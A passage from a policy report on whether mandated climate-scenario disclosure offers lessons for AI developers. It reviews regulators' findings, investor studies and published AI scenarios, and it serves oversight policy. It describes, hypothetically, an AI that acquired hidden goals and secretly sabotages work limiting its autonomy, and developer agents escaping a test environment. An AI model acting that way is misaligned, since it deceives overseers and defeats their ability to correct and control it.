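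A legal duty therefore seems fairly effective at getting companies to disclose scenario analyses, at least among large listed companies. It would probably also work for frontier developers, which are few, rich and easy to identify. The content of the disclosures is a harder problem.

### Analysis that could belong to anyone

The FCA found that some companies claimed to have made disclosures that were in fact "very limited in content". The gap was especially wide for the governance disclosure on management's role in dealing with climate risk. Of the 171 companies, 98% claimed to have made this disclosure as the TCFD recommended. But when FCA staff checked the 31 reports against the TCFD's guidance, only about half were even partly consistent with it.

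Companies overclaimed less about having analysed scenarios, but some said little about how a scenario would affect their strategy or how the strategy might need to change. In a parallel review of 25 companies, mostly larger ones in climate-intensive industries, Britain's accounting regulator found that only seven put numbers on their resilience.

The most detailed criticism comes from New Zealand, one of the first countries to make climate reporting compulsory. Its Financial Markets Authority (FMA) reviewed 70 of the first statements and reported in *Climate-related Disclosures* (2024) that they met its expectations overall, but that almost all needed some improvement.

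A New Zealand company has to describe briefly how the future develops in each of its scenarios. Some companies left these narratives out, some wrote one or two sentences, and some listed assumptions about a future state of the world without explaining how it would come about. A cement maker might write, for example, that in 2050 the carbon price is $250 a tonne and most buildings use low-carbon materials. A reader would not learn when the price starts to rise, or whether the company would have time to refit a kiln first.

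Some companies also seemed to treat a future with 1.5°C of warming as low risk, one with 3°C as high risk, and a third scenario as in between. This is a serious mistake, because limiting warming to 1.5°C would require drastic changes in policy and technology. The cement maker might suffer less from floods in that future, but it could face the $150 carbon price that pushes it into a loss. A company that ranks scenarios by temperature alone may therefore never test its strategy against the one that would hurt it most.

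AI developers could make a similar mistake if they ranked scenarios by how capable the models become. A developer whose models had stalled might come under financial pressure and cut its spending on safeguards, so a scenario with slow progress could be less safe than its ranking suggests.

Other statements explained at length how the company had built its scenarios, but not what it had learned from applying them to its own business. Some reproduced long lists of industry-wide risks without explaining which ones mattered to the company. Several companies mentioned climate-related events such as Cyclone Gabrielle, which hit New Zealand in February 2023, without explaining whether or how these events had affected them.

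The FMA reviewed another 39 first-year statements in *Climate-related Disclosures* (2025) and came to broadly the same conclusions. The quality varied widely, and the best statements needed few changes. One technical weakness was that some companies identified physical risks using only the average result of several climate models. If some models project much more rain and others much less, the average may show slightly more, and a company that looks only at the average will miss the risk of drought. An average of expert forecasts about AI could hide disagreement in the same way.

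The FMA's *2026 Climate-related Disclosures Insights Report* (2026), which covers 62 second-year statements, found that companies were writing clearer reports and had improved their emissions figures and their descriptions of governance and risk management. The FMA's summary doesn't list better scenario narratives among the improvements.

The regulator was less happy with how companies described physical risk. Altiorem's *Climate-related disclosures* (2026), a summary of the full review, explains that companies often failed to connect a hazard such as flooding to the particular buildings or operations it threatened. A climate scientist hired by the FMA found that companies often used data that wasn't the most suitable for the hazard. A regulator without such an expert might have accepted those analyses, because they would have looked specific and technical.

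Some of the FMA's remedies for vagueness are simple enough to copy. It told companies to replace words such as "regularly" with "monthly" or "six times during the reporting period". It also said that a company with no targets or actions in response to a material risk must make this clear to readers. Under a similar rule, a frontier developer with no plan for a loss of control would have to say so, rather than state only that it takes safety seriously.

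### Shared scenarios and different answers

Companies could use the same reference scenarios to make their filings easier to compare, and in Australia many of them did. Of the 33 companies in the AASB review, 76% cited scenarios from the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science. Another 55% cited the NGFS, a network of central banks and supervisors, and 42% cited the International Energy Agency. (Many companies cited more than one source.)

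The reports still varied despite these common sources. Each body publishes several scenarios, so two companies can both cite the IPCC and test quite different futures. The companies also described the scenarios with different names and temperature outcomes. In New Zealand, the FMA found that some companies didn't explain whether or how they had altered the reference scenarios.

Companies' analyses can also cover different time periods. Libatique reports that some Australian companies treated five years as the long term, while some resources companies looked 25 years ahead. A mine flood in year 12 would be included in the 25-year analysis but not the five-year one. The standard ties these periods to each company's planning cycle, but Finity pointed out that many physical risks are more likely to appear after that cycle. AI has the opposite problem, because a jump in capabilities could come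 before an annual planning cycle ends.

All 33 companies described the expected financial effects of climate change in words, and 21 of them (64%) also quantified the effects of at least some risks or opportunities. Those 21 include companies that did a calculation and concluded there would be no effect, and they did not necessarily publish a number for each scenario. The other 12 gave no numbers, which the standard allows when, among other reasons, the numbers would be too uncertain to be useful.

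The 33 disclosures averaged about 28 pages and ranged from 7 to 79, but length was a poor guide to quality. The companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), found that some companies had mixed the required information with so much voluntary material that readers couldn't easily tell the two apart. ASIC (2026) also found that some companies had told investors in earlier years that extreme weather had hurt their finances, but didn't identify similar weather as a future risk or give any information about it.

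ASIC could spot this omission because it could compare the new sustainability reports with the companies' earlier announcements and accounts. The reports alone would not have revealed it. An AI regulator could similarly compare a developer's scenarios with its past incident reports. If a developer's agents had broken out of a test environment in July, for example, the developer would find it hard to defend a scenario report published in December that assumed the isolation would always hold.

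Singapore's experience seems similar. Eco-Business' *Singapore's top listed firms face climate data gaps* calls the first year of reports under the country's new rules "cautious and uneven".

### Analysis that stays inside the company

According to Libatique, Finity found that most of the 26 Australian companies had carried out detailed quantitative analysis, broken down by business unit and region, but published only high-level summaries. The companies that acknowledged the lack of a link to their financial statements cited commercial sensitivity and uncertainty about how to measure and present the figures. *Australia’s first mandatory climate disclosures reveal wide variation in approach, Finity finds* (2026), an Eco News release about the review, describes the companies' public disclosure as "cautious".

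If Finity is right, many companies with generic filings did analyse their climate risks, so the bland text does not show that the mandate produced only a formality. A mandate can make managers analyse a risk without informing anyone else. Even then, the managers may or may not use the analysis.

The evidence for this is thin, however. Finity helped several of the companies prepare their disclosures, so it had seen some of the internal work, but it's unclear how it could know what most of the 26 had done. It also sells this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in describing its quality favourably. No regulator has confirmed the finding by inspecting the companies' files.

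ASIC found that some companies put disclaimers in or near their climate reports saying that readers should not rely on the information to make investment decisions, or that the company took no responsibility for the accuracy or completeness of some of it. The law requires these reports so that investors can use them, and ASIC told companies that such disclaimers aren't allowed.

In *Mandatory climate related financial reporting* (2026), the law firm Allens advises companies to avoid broad disclaimers about the accuracy of forward-looking statements that the standard requires, but it sees a role for explaining that the data and methods behind a scenario analysis are still developing. The distinction makes sense because "We assumed that demand for cement would stay constant, and we don't know whether it will" helps a reader judge the result in a way that "do not rely on this report" doesn't.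 Allens adds that auditors had reportedly objected to the broad disclaimers too.

Companies were this cautious even though Australian law temporarily shields them from most private lawsuits over their scenario analyses. We would expect this from the invented example of the frontier developer, where a safe harbour alone still left the developer better off filing a vague report than a specific one. Companies and their lawyers may also need time to trust a new protection.

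Compulsory reporting may even have made some companies less open. Finity found that some had weakened emissions targets they had published voluntarily, and linked this to growing legal and reputational scrutiny of such targets. The finding doesn't show whether companies more often dropped unrealistic promises, which would make their reports more honest, or abandoned serious ones.

Withholding information would probably be a bigger problem with AI. A developer, unlike a cement maker, can argue that publishing details of its safeguards would help an attacker. Readers would find it hard to tell when the developer was abusing that excuse.

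### Analysis that never reaches the accounts

A company can also publish a good scenario analysis and ignore it in its financial statements. *Accounting guidance with illustrative examples paves the way* (2026), from the Canadian climate law group CCLI, gives the example of a company that promises to phase out its fossil fuel assets and reach net zero by 2040. In its accounts, it spreads the cost of those assets over a useful life of 30 years without acknowledging the inconsistency.

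Suppose the cement maker's older kiln is worth $60 million in its accounts. If the company expects the kiln to run for another 30 years, it records a cost of $2 million a year as the kiln wears out. If it expects to close the kiln in 10 years, the cost is $6 million a year, which lowers its annual profit by $4 million. A company that assumes 30 years and then closes the kiln after 10 will have recorded only $20 million of the cost, and must write off the other $40 million at once. (This ignores any scrap value.)

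A company's accounts rest on what it expects to happen, so they don't have to match every scenario. The cement maker can report that it would close the kiln if the carbon price passed $100, and still use a 30-year life for the kiln in its accounts because it expects a lower price. But it should explain this, so that an investor who expects a higher price can adjust the figures. The company in the CCLI example has a worse problem, because it prepared its accounts on the assumption that it would break its own promise.

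Few of the 26 companies in Finity's review tried to connect their climate findings to their financial statements, although the Australian standard explicitly requires it. The TCFD found that in 2022, when reporting was mostly voluntary, companies were four times more likely to put climate information in sustainability and annual reports than in their financial filings. In New Zealand's second year of reporting, according to Altiorem, the FMA found that some companies left out figures for the current effects of climate change or gave information that didn't fit well with their financial statements.

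Part of the difficulty is the time span that scenario analyses cover. *Five key takeaways from the Corporate Disclosures* (2026), from the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, reports that they often look decades ahead, sometimes to 2050 or later, which doesn't match the periods companies use for financial planning. For example, a finance department with a five-year budget has no obvious place to put a loss in 2045.

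For a frontier developer, the closest equivalent of financial accounts may be its release schedule and its budget for computing power. Suppose it reports that in one scenario a safeguard would be six months late, and that it would delay the next model until the safeguard was ready. If it has also promised customers the model on a fixed date and has no plan for a delay, the scenario analysis probably hasn't affected its business decisions. Investors and regulators would need to see both the analysis and the release schedule to notice the mismatch.

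### Whether mandates improved the filings

Regulators say their rules worked. The FCA saw improvements in the quantity and quality of British disclosures. ASIC judged Australia's compulsory reports better and more consistent than the earlier voluntary ones. It later found marked progress in a sample of 40 reports, according to International Adviser's *ASIC publishes eight key actions for organisations drafting sustainability reports* (2026). ASIC commissioner Kate O'Rourke said companies seemed to be engaging more meaningfully with climate risk, and some had adapted their governance and risk management.

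The British evidence usefully compares the same 31 companies before and after the rule, but some of them might have started publishing scenario results anyway. In the TCFD's worldwide review, the share of companies publishing such results rose from 4% in 2020 to 9% in 2021, though most of those companies faced no such rule. The British share rose by more than 30 percentage points, against 5 worldwide, but the two increases are hard to compare because FCA staff and the TCFD's software used different tests. The rule probably accounts for much of the British increase, but not necessarily all of it.

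Australia provides stronger evidence that a mandate gets companies to do scenario analysis. In 2022 the TCFD's software found scenario results for only 11% of companies in the Asia-Pacific region, while all 33 of the listed Australian companies reported an analysis for 2025. Differences in the companies and the methods can't plausibly explain the whole gap.

The evidence on quality is weaker. ASIC had complained in its *Reporting and audit update issue 1* that voluntary scenario disclosures lacked detail about their assumptions. After reviewing the compulsory reports, it was still asking companies to disclose their assumptions clearly, to consider giving numbers as well as words, and to explain how the sustainability report connects to the accounts. Cueto (2026), in *Insurers face gaps in climate metrics*, sums up the review of 40 reports as showing better quality overall, but with forward-looking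 disclosure, which includes scenario analysis, still lagging.

The regulators were also judging rules that they enforce, and they rarely said how many reports had each fault. Some of the apparent progress in New Zealand may come from the choice of companies, because the FMA concentrated on larger companies in its second year, and larger companies tend to report better. The early Australian reviews by the AASB and ASIC drew on listed companies, but 225 of the 259 reports for 2025 that ASIC had received by 6 May 2026 came from unlisted companies, which may have less practice in writing for investors.

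The reviewers know least about the companies' internal work. The FMA did not ask any company for its underlying records in the first two years of reporting, and it plans to examine them routinely only from the fourth. Until then, it can't establish whether a one-sentence scenario summarises an afternoon of work or months of it.

This gradual approach is reasonable for a new duty that covers many companies with little experience of the method. But four years is a long time in AI. A regulator overseeing five or so frontier developers could read every report and ask for the records behind it from the start. Without those records, the regulator, like the FMA, could see that an answer was thin but not whether the developer had a better one.

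## Whether climate scenario disclosure changed decisions or prices

Many companies say climate scenario analysis improved how they manage risk, but it has seldom changed their strategy. Investors seem to value companies that do the analysis, yet they mostly ignore companies' estimates of what climate change will cost them. Regulators have used the reports mainly to ask companies for better reports. The evidence comes largely from companies' own accounts and from statistics on thousands of listed firms, so it offers little direct insight into a handful of AI developers.

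### What managers did with the results

Robert Charnock's *Climate Scenario Analysis* (2021) provides the closest look inside companies, reporting on interviews with 44 people at 16 of them. Britain's accounting regulator commissioned the study, which came out the same year that Britain's reporting rule for premium-listed companies took effect.

Some companies made practical changes. Several looked for and invested in alternatives to raw materials that climate change might make scarce. A utility wrote a template that prompted site managers to consider how conditions at their sites might change. But most teams used the results only for risk management. In only four interviews, teams described discussing whether to move the business away from carbon-intensive sectors.

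One company in the study took a "tick box" approach. It paid consultants to help it meet the minimum requirements, learned little, and kept the work separate from its strategic planning. Other interviewees thought this would cost as much as doing the analysis properly. If so, box-ticking can waste a lot of money. Most interviewees worked for early, willing adopters, and several suspected that box-ticking was more common at other companies.

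The need to publish both helped and hindered the analysis. An interviewee at a communications company found disclosure "unexpectedly powerful" for getting divisions to commit in writing to which climate risks affected them most. Another interviewee in the same industry feared that it would discourage divisions from raising their worst cases. All three teams that tried to publish the financial effects of different scenarios met resistance from their chief financial officers. The second interviewee said that because no rule set the scenarios, "you can essentially pick what you want". If a regulator wrote the scenario, chief financial officers might resist less, since their company would be analyzing the same scenario as its rivals and wouldn't be choosing to predict its own failure.

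Published reports could also mislead readers about how companies used the analysis. Some stated that the company had not used it for planning or strategy, but the people Charnock interviewed described trying to do so.

Four years later, the FCA (2025) reviewed its climate reporting rules for asset managers, life insurers and pension providers, which must report on the whole firm and on individual investment products. It read 10 firm-wide reports and 77 product reports, and spoke to seven firms and to trade associations. The FCA concluded that the rules had made firms consider climate risk more and helped bring it into their decisions. This conclusion relies heavily on what firms told their regulator, and the published findings give no example of an investment that a firm bought, sold or avoided as a result.

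Only about half of the product reports showed how all three required scenarios would affect the fund. Firms said few retail investors responded to the reports, and some firms thought the reports were too complex for these investors. The FCA also said the reports were often hard to find.

Others saw less effect on decisions. In early research for New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, companies were unsure whether reporting had affected their decisions or where they put their money. In 2023, the pensions consultancy LCP said British rules had improved pension schemes' governance but there were concerns about "limited action", according to Professional Pensions' *DWP urged to adapt TCFD regs*. Both judgments came within about two years of the first reports, which is early to expect long-term investments to change.

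### What investors noticed

Many institutional investors say climate risk reporting is as important as financial reporting, according to a survey in *Institutional Investors’ Views and Preferences on Climate Risk Disclosure* (Ilhan, Krueger and colleagues, 2020). Share prices are a better test of whether investors use these reports.

Few studies separate scenario analysis from other climate disclosure. *Are climate scenario analysis disclosures valued by investors?* (Ding, Jona and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It uses the answers that listed American companies gave from 2018 to 2022 to CDP, a non-profit that sends companies a long climate questionnaire every year. Companies that did scenario analysis had higher market valuations, especially if they said it informed their strategy. *Beyond Disclosure*, a summary by co-author Potter, reports that quantitative analysis was associated with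 higher valuations only at companies able to do it properly, but doesn't give the size of the difference. Because the study compares companies by whether and how they did the analysis, it can't show that investors learned anything from the scenarios themselves.

Studies of the risks companies reported to CDP are less encouraging. *TCFD Reporting* (Demers, Hendrikse and Metzner, 2024) examined 5,454 companies in 26 advanced economies. Companies that listed more risks from the shift to a low-carbon economy, such as new regulation, had lower market values, as if investors saw these risks as hidden debts. The number of physical risks listed, such as floods, was unrelated to market value.

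The study also found that companies that answered CDP's questionnaire had narrower bid-ask spreads, except in the United States and Japan. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, and it tends to widen when traders fear that others know more than they do. Disclosure may therefore have informed traders without raising the value of the company.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Climate-Related Financial Impact Disclosures Relevant to Equity Markets?* (2025) summarises a later study by the same authors and Bjarne Brié. They examined companies' estimates of how much climate change would cost or earn them. The average company put its climate risks at about 5% of its assets, enough to matter to any investor who believed the estimate. Yet the estimates had no overall relation to market value or to the bid-ask spread. Some companies had entered placeholders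 such as "1" or "100", and 42% of the estimates were of low quality or had too little explanation to support them.

Removing the worst estimates made no difference. Investors did seem to mark down companies that reported physical risks as imminent or transition risks as likely. They mostly ignored estimates of future opportunities, even though these helped to predict companies' later green revenue. The fact that investors ignore a disclosure therefore doesn't prove that it is empty. (These estimates covered climate risks and opportunities in general, and did not necessarily come from a scenario analysis.)

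Scenarios are particularly hard to price. Researchers at the French business school EDHEC (2024) point out that reference scenarios without probabilities have no implications for an asset's price. The cement maker reported a $50 million profit in its mild scenario and a $50 million loss in its severe one. If the mild scenario has a 90% chance, the expected profit is $40 million, but if each has a 50% chance, it is zero. Investors can't tell from the company's report which estimate is closer to the truth.

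An AI developer would find it even harder to estimate the probability of losing control of a model. But a regulator has less need for that estimate, because it can learn that a shutdown would take seven hours without knowing how likely the emergency is.

### Studies that found a positive reaction

Hejrani's *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework* provides the most direct evidence that investors welcome climate disclosure. It used software to count the words about climate in American companies' annual filings, covering more than 45,000 company-years. After 2017, companies that supported the TCFD added about 280 more of these words than other companies did, compared with an average of about 3,000 per filing.

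Hejrani then measured abnormal returns over the three days around each filing. To exclude repeated text, Hejrani counted only climate disclosure beyond what the company's previous filing and characteristics would predict. In 2018, each extra 1,000 words from a TCFD supporter was associated with an abnormal return about 0.04 percentage points higher, or about $4 million for a company worth $10 billion.

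The study concludes that investors reacted positively after 2017, but the results for total climate disclosure by supporters were significant only in 2018, not in 2019 or 2020. The 2018 effect was larger for text about strategy, roughly 0.5 percentage points per 1,000 words. Strategy is the TCFD heading that includes scenario analysis, but it also covers climate risks and opportunities in general, so the scenarios may not have contributed to the effect.

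Researchers at Kyushu University found that, in industries where climate change is a major concern, companies that followed the TCFD's guidelines had a lower cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand. They found no clear evidence that environmental commitments had the same effect (*Companies that mitigate climate change reduce their cost of capital, finds study*, 2024). The study did not isolate the effect of scenario disclosure.

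*From Words to Wealth* (Ding, Shen and Zhang, 2025) ranked companies by the climate text in more than 200,000 annual reports from 26 countries. An investor who bought shares at one end of the ranking and bet against those at the other would have earned a risk-adjusted 5.11% a year. The text may have contained information that investors were slow to use, or the adjustment may have missed some of the risk.

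### How researchers measure boilerplate

Researchers often call a disclosure "cheap talk" if it is easy to make and commits the company to nothing. Julia Bingler and colleagues trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to look for it. Their 2022 study found that companies that supported the TCFD reported mainly on governance and risk management. *Evaluating TCFD Reporting* (Auzepy, Lenz and colleagues, 2022) describes these as the least material of the four TCFD headings. Scenario analysis comes under strategy, one of the headings the companies neglected.

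Bingler and colleagues later built an index of cheap talk, which is roughly the share of a company's climate commitments that are vague (*Detecting Greenwashing*, 2025). Among large companies in the MSCI World share index, those with more cheap talk tended to have worse news coverage and faster-growing emissions, according to *Discourse vs emissions* (2025). Companies had less cheap talk when investors pressed them specifically about climate. Vague text can therefore be a warning sign about a company, but the index covers climate commitments, not scenarios.

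In 2016 the accounting researchers Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured the specificity of companies' ordinary risk warnings by counting names, places, dates and amounts, and dividing by the total number of words. "Carbon prices may rise and increase our costs" scores zero. "We estimate a carbon price of $150 by 2030 would cost our Leeds kiln $40 million" has four specific items in 16 words, so it scores 25%. When warnings were more specific, share prices reacted more strongly and analysts were better able to assess a company's risk.

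Another measure compares the word counts in this year's filing with those in last year's. Suppose "flood" appears three times and "carbon" four times in last year's filing, and this year the counts are reversed. Software multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results, which gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. It then divides by the "length" of each list of counts, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for both, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two filings that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two with no words in common score 0.

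Stephen Brown and Jennifer Tucker applied this method in 2011 to the section of American annual reports where managers discuss results. Share prices moved more when the text changed more, but analysts didn't revise their earnings forecasts more. Over time the sections grew longer, changed less from year to year and had less effect on prices. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found in 2020 that companies that changed their filings tended to have lower share returns over the following months, so investors were apparently slow to notice bad news.

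New risk warnings generally lower a company's share price, as Hejrani notes in a review of this research, but one of the studies found that such warnings became less informative after the 2008–09 financial crisis. The research suggests that investors respond more to specific, new text than to text they have seen before. But it covers risks in general, and a company can more easily be specific about a lawsuit it faces than about an imagined future.

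These measures don't show whether a statement is true. BP's oil spill plan might have scored well for specificity because it was full of names and phone numbers. A similarity score comparing the plan with those of BP's rivals would have been more useful, because it would have revealed the copied passages. An AI regulator could use both measures to decide which reports to read first, but developers would soon learn to add dates and reword old paragraphs.

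### Whether disclosure caused the differences

Companies that do scenario analysis may be better run. Suppose there are 100 well-managed companies worth $12 billion each and 100 poorly managed ones worth $10 billion each. If 80 of the well-managed companies and 20 of the poorly managed ones do scenario analysis, the companies that do it are worth $11.6 billion on average and the rest $10.4 billion. Scenario analysis would appear to add $1.2 billion to a company's value even if it had no effect.

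Companies that choose scenario analysis differ from others. *From Boardrooms to Employees*, which covers 2,944 companies, found that those with more women on the board, in management and in the workforce were more likely to adopt it. Demers and colleagues found that companies with a sustainability committee on the board and better environmental performance were more likely to disclose climate risks. Researchers can adjust for these differences, but whether a chief executive listens to bad news is hard to measure.

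Hejrani compares TCFD supporters with other companies before and after 2017, which removes differences between the groups that stay constant over time. The two groups' climate disclosures had followed similar trends before 2017, which makes the comparison more credible. But companies chose whether to support the TCFD, and supporters may have been about to take climate change more seriously anyway. The comparison also covers only how much companies wrote, not what they did.

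A legal mandate should help, because it makes reluctant companies do the analysis too. But the British companies in Charnock's study faced several pressures at once. Investors and customers were asking for scenario analysis, CDP was including the TCFD's recommendations in its ratings, and some companies had to deal with the Bank of England's climate exercise or with long-term water planning rules. If a company changed its strategy, even its own managers might not know which pressure was responsible.

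### What regulators did with the reports

Regulators have responded to the reports mostly by trying to improve the reporting. Britain's Pensions Regulator planned to track the share of climate reports that show an understanding of scenario analysis, according to its *Climate adaptation report 2025* (2025). Its *Review of climate related disclosures year 2* also told pension trustees that their reports should result from strategic decisions.

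The FCA responded to its 2025 review by looking for ways to simplify the rules. In June 2026 it proposed changes to investment fund reporting that it thought could save the industry £20 million a year, according to BusinessGreen's *FCA moves to simplify UK climate risk reporting for investment funds* (2026). That September, after companies complained about cost and competitiveness, it dropped a plan to make listed companies meet a new climate standard, so they can still explain why they haven't complied instead. Seers (2026) reports this in *UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies*. Reporting requirements are hard to defend against complaints about cost when few people appear to use the reports, and a mandate for AI could be cut back for the same reason.

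Disclosure regulators also have limited powers. The FCA can ask a cement maker for a clearer report, but it can't make the company close a kiln. The Fed's stress tests influenced banks' behavior more because a bad result could restrict a bank's dividends. The EU's AI Office could similarly use a scenario report as a reason to test or restrict a model, so the record of climate disclosure may understate what an AI regulator could do with such a report.

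### Why a handful of AI developers is different

Researchers couldn't repeat the share-price studies for AI. Suppose a company's shares typically move by 3% over three days for reasons unrelated to its filing. Across the 551 TCFD supporters in Hejrani's 2018 sample, these movements largely cancel out, so an average reaction of about 0.3% would be detectable. With five developers, the reaction would have to be about 2.7%, and in practice larger, because AI companies' shares tend to rise and fall together. Privately held developers have no daily share price to study, and Alphabet's share price reflects its other businesses as well as Google's AI models.

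Investors seem to price climate risks that companies call imminent. A jump in AI capabilities could come within a year, so investors might pay more attention to AI scenarios than to climate ones, but the climate studies can't establish that they would.

The interviews with managers are probably a better guide, although they cover only 16 companies. A developer trying to sell shares would have the same reason as those British companies to avoid publishing its worst case.

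Because there are so few developers, a regulator could check directly whether the analysis had changed anything. For instance, the developer that needed seven hours to shut down escaped agents could cut that to four by letting the engineer on duty order the shutdown without waiting for an executive. The regulator could ask for a dated record of that decision and run another drill to confirm the improvement.

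## Whether AI scenarios can be made specific and comparable

AI scenarios can be specific enough to check, but mainly when they cover a developer's own safeguards and responses. Estimates of public harm are much weaker, and in one recent project they differed by more than a factor of ten. Published AI scenarios contain few figures that a company could use in a calculation, the way a cement maker can use a carbon price. A regulator could still get comparable answers by asking every developer how it would respond to the same event.

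### What climate scenarios supply

Many climate filings use reference scenarios, which an outside body publishes so that different organisations can use the same ones. The IPCC's scenarios start from accounts of how technology, population and consumption might develop. Climate scientists turn these accounts into paths for emissions and then for temperature (Somaiya and Holden, 2026, *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?*). The International Energy Agency's scenarios add projections of energy demand and prices.

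The NGFS, the network of central banks and supervisors, provides more of what a company needs. *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes seven scenarios. In one, governments keep only the policies they already have, and in another the world reaches net zero emissions by 2050. All seven start from the same projections, in which the world has 9.5 billion people in 2050 and its GDP grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion. Three models then calculate carbon prices, energy prices and the mix of technologies, using climate targets that governments had set by March 2024.

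The cement maker from the first section could apply these figures directly. NGFS (2024) estimated that it would take a carbon price of around $300 a tonne by 2035 to put the world on course for net zero in 2050. On 1 million tonnes of emissions that is $300 million a year, which would turn the company's $100 million profit into a $200 million loss if its customers paid none of the cost. The price is twice the one in the company's own severe scenario, though five years later. (It is the models' estimate of what cutting one more tonne of emissions would cost, so it doesn't predict what any government will charge.)

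### How one study's error spread

In November 2024 the NGFS adopted a new damage function, a formula that converts changes in temperature and rainfall into lost economic output. It came from a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* that April. With the new formula, the NGFS's estimate of the loss in 2050 rose from 2–5% of global GDP, depending on the scenario, to 7–15%.

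Two critiques appeared in August 2025. One found that the study's results depended heavily on faulty economic data for one country, Uzbekistan. The study had projected that climate change would cut global GDP by 62% by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies had projected, but without Uzbekistan its estimate was close to theirs. The other critique argued that the study understated its uncertainty because it treated regions whose economies move together as separate pieces of evidence.

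Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Kotz and his colleagues retracted the study on 3 December 2025 because they had decided the changes were too large for a correction. Their revised analysis put the loss of income after 26 years at 17% instead of 19%, with a wider range of uncertainty. The second critic said the revised analysis still ignored many links between regions.

A fault in one country's data had therefore reached scenarios that banks and companies around the world rely on. It did less harm than it might have, partly because the NGFS could identify which of its figures depended on the study. NGFS (2025) told users that the figures covering only the shift to a low-carbon economy were unaffected, except those from one model run. Several central banks had also based their stress tests on earlier versions of the scenarios (Forvis Mazars, *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*).

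A company that had named the version and variables it used could quickly find out whether the retraction affected its filing. If it had written only that it used NGFS scenarios, its readers would have to guess. Sharing a source spreads errors, but it also lets critics concentrate on one estimate. If each company had invented its own damage estimate, probably nobody would have looked closely enough to notice a problem with the data for Uzbekistan.

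Reference scenarios also go out of date, and AI scenarios would need revising far more often than climate ones. Somaiya and Holden note that scientists developing the next set of climate scenarios now consider the best-known high-emissions pathway implausible, because of climate policy, the cost of renewable energy and recent emission trends. According to PIK's *NGFS VI*, the NGFS updates its scenarios every two years and planned to replace the disputed method at the end of 2026.

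Somaiya and Holden's main finding is that the largest uncertainty is how much economic damage a given amount of warming would cause. Economists disagree about whether a hotter climate lowers output, permanently slows its growth, causes occasional disasters, or does some combination of these. It is similarly uncertain how much harm follows from what an AI model can do.

### The scenarios that exist for AI

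Governments have begun to publish scenarios for AI. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures built from six uncertainties, including capability, security and global cooperation, and scores each future from 1 to 5 on all six. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028, and in 2030 AI still struggles with open-ended tasks. "Take-Off" scores 5 for capability and 1 for security. In that scenario, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029. The most advanced one, which acquired hidden goals in training, controls critical systems and secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy.

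Take-Off would be a good starting point for a loss-of-control analysis because it describes particular failures. People dismiss warnings under competitive pressure, fixes only appear to work, and the system's reasoning becomes too opaque to verify. A developer could say which of its safeguards would catch each failure. But developers can't use a security score of 1 in a calculation, and two developers could interpret it differently. The Office wrote the scenarios for government policy teams and encourages them to work out the details for their own fields.

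The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has its own set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) considers futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as problem solving and creativity. It also charts how long a person would take to do the software tasks that AI can complete alone. This measure is the closest in either set to a carbon price, because it has a unit and anyone can compare a new model with it. In the scenario where progress continues, by 2030 AI can do many digital tasks that would take a professional a month.

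The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, drew on these scenarios, according to the OECD's page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Agreement between the report and the scenarios therefore isn't independent confirmation, and an error in the OECD's work could spread as the error in the climate study did.

Independent groups have written scenarios too. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an explosion in machine intelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains more numbers, including estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research at different dates. But it follows a single course of events with two endings, so a company that tested itself only against *AI 2027* would not learn how it would fare if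 AI developed differently.

| What a company needs | Climate scenarios | AI scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| A common background | Population and GDP | Narratives about jobs, trade and rivalry between countries |
| A driver with a unit and dates | Carbon and energy prices | Length of tasks AI can complete; otherwise mostly scores from 1 to 5 |
| Specific hazards | Indicators for drought, heat, storms and floods | Descriptions of cyberattacks and rogue systems, without rates |
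| A way to convert hazards into harm | Damage functions, which economists dispute | Early risk models, tested mainly on cyberattacks |

The AI scenario sets are also ageing quickly. The Government Office for Science developed its first scenarios in 2023 but didn't publish them until April 2025. The OECD's scenarios use information up to October 2025 and include, as a plausible outcome, a plateau at about that month's level of AI capability. The newer British set came out four months after the OECD's and includes no such plateau. Even its lowest capability score represents AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026.

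### Estimating harm step by step

Researchers have started to fill in the last row of the table. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, calls for models that trace the causal steps from an AI capability to the harm it leads to. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one detailed method, from the research organisation SaferAI. It points out that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which are only the source of the risk.

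Their method multiplies how often someone starts a harmful chain of events by the probability that the whole chain succeeds and by the harm if it does. For cyberattacks, the team first combines types of attacker, target and attack. This gives 560 combinations, so the team models a representative few. It then estimates the risk without AI, using past incidents where possible.

Experts then estimate how AI changes each number. They look at test tasks of increasing difficulty and consider what would follow if each were the hardest task an AI model could reliably do. For instance, they might estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain type of malware. They answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again, giving a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values. Finally, a computer picks a random value for each number, multiplies the values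 together, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible totals.

The earlier example of an attack on hospital computers shows how uncertainty builds up. The table keeps the three figures from that example and adds damage of $400 million per successful attack. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each of these four best guesses is correct to within a factor of two.

| Estimate | Low | Best guess | High |
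|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of those that succeed | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200 million | $400 million | $800 million |
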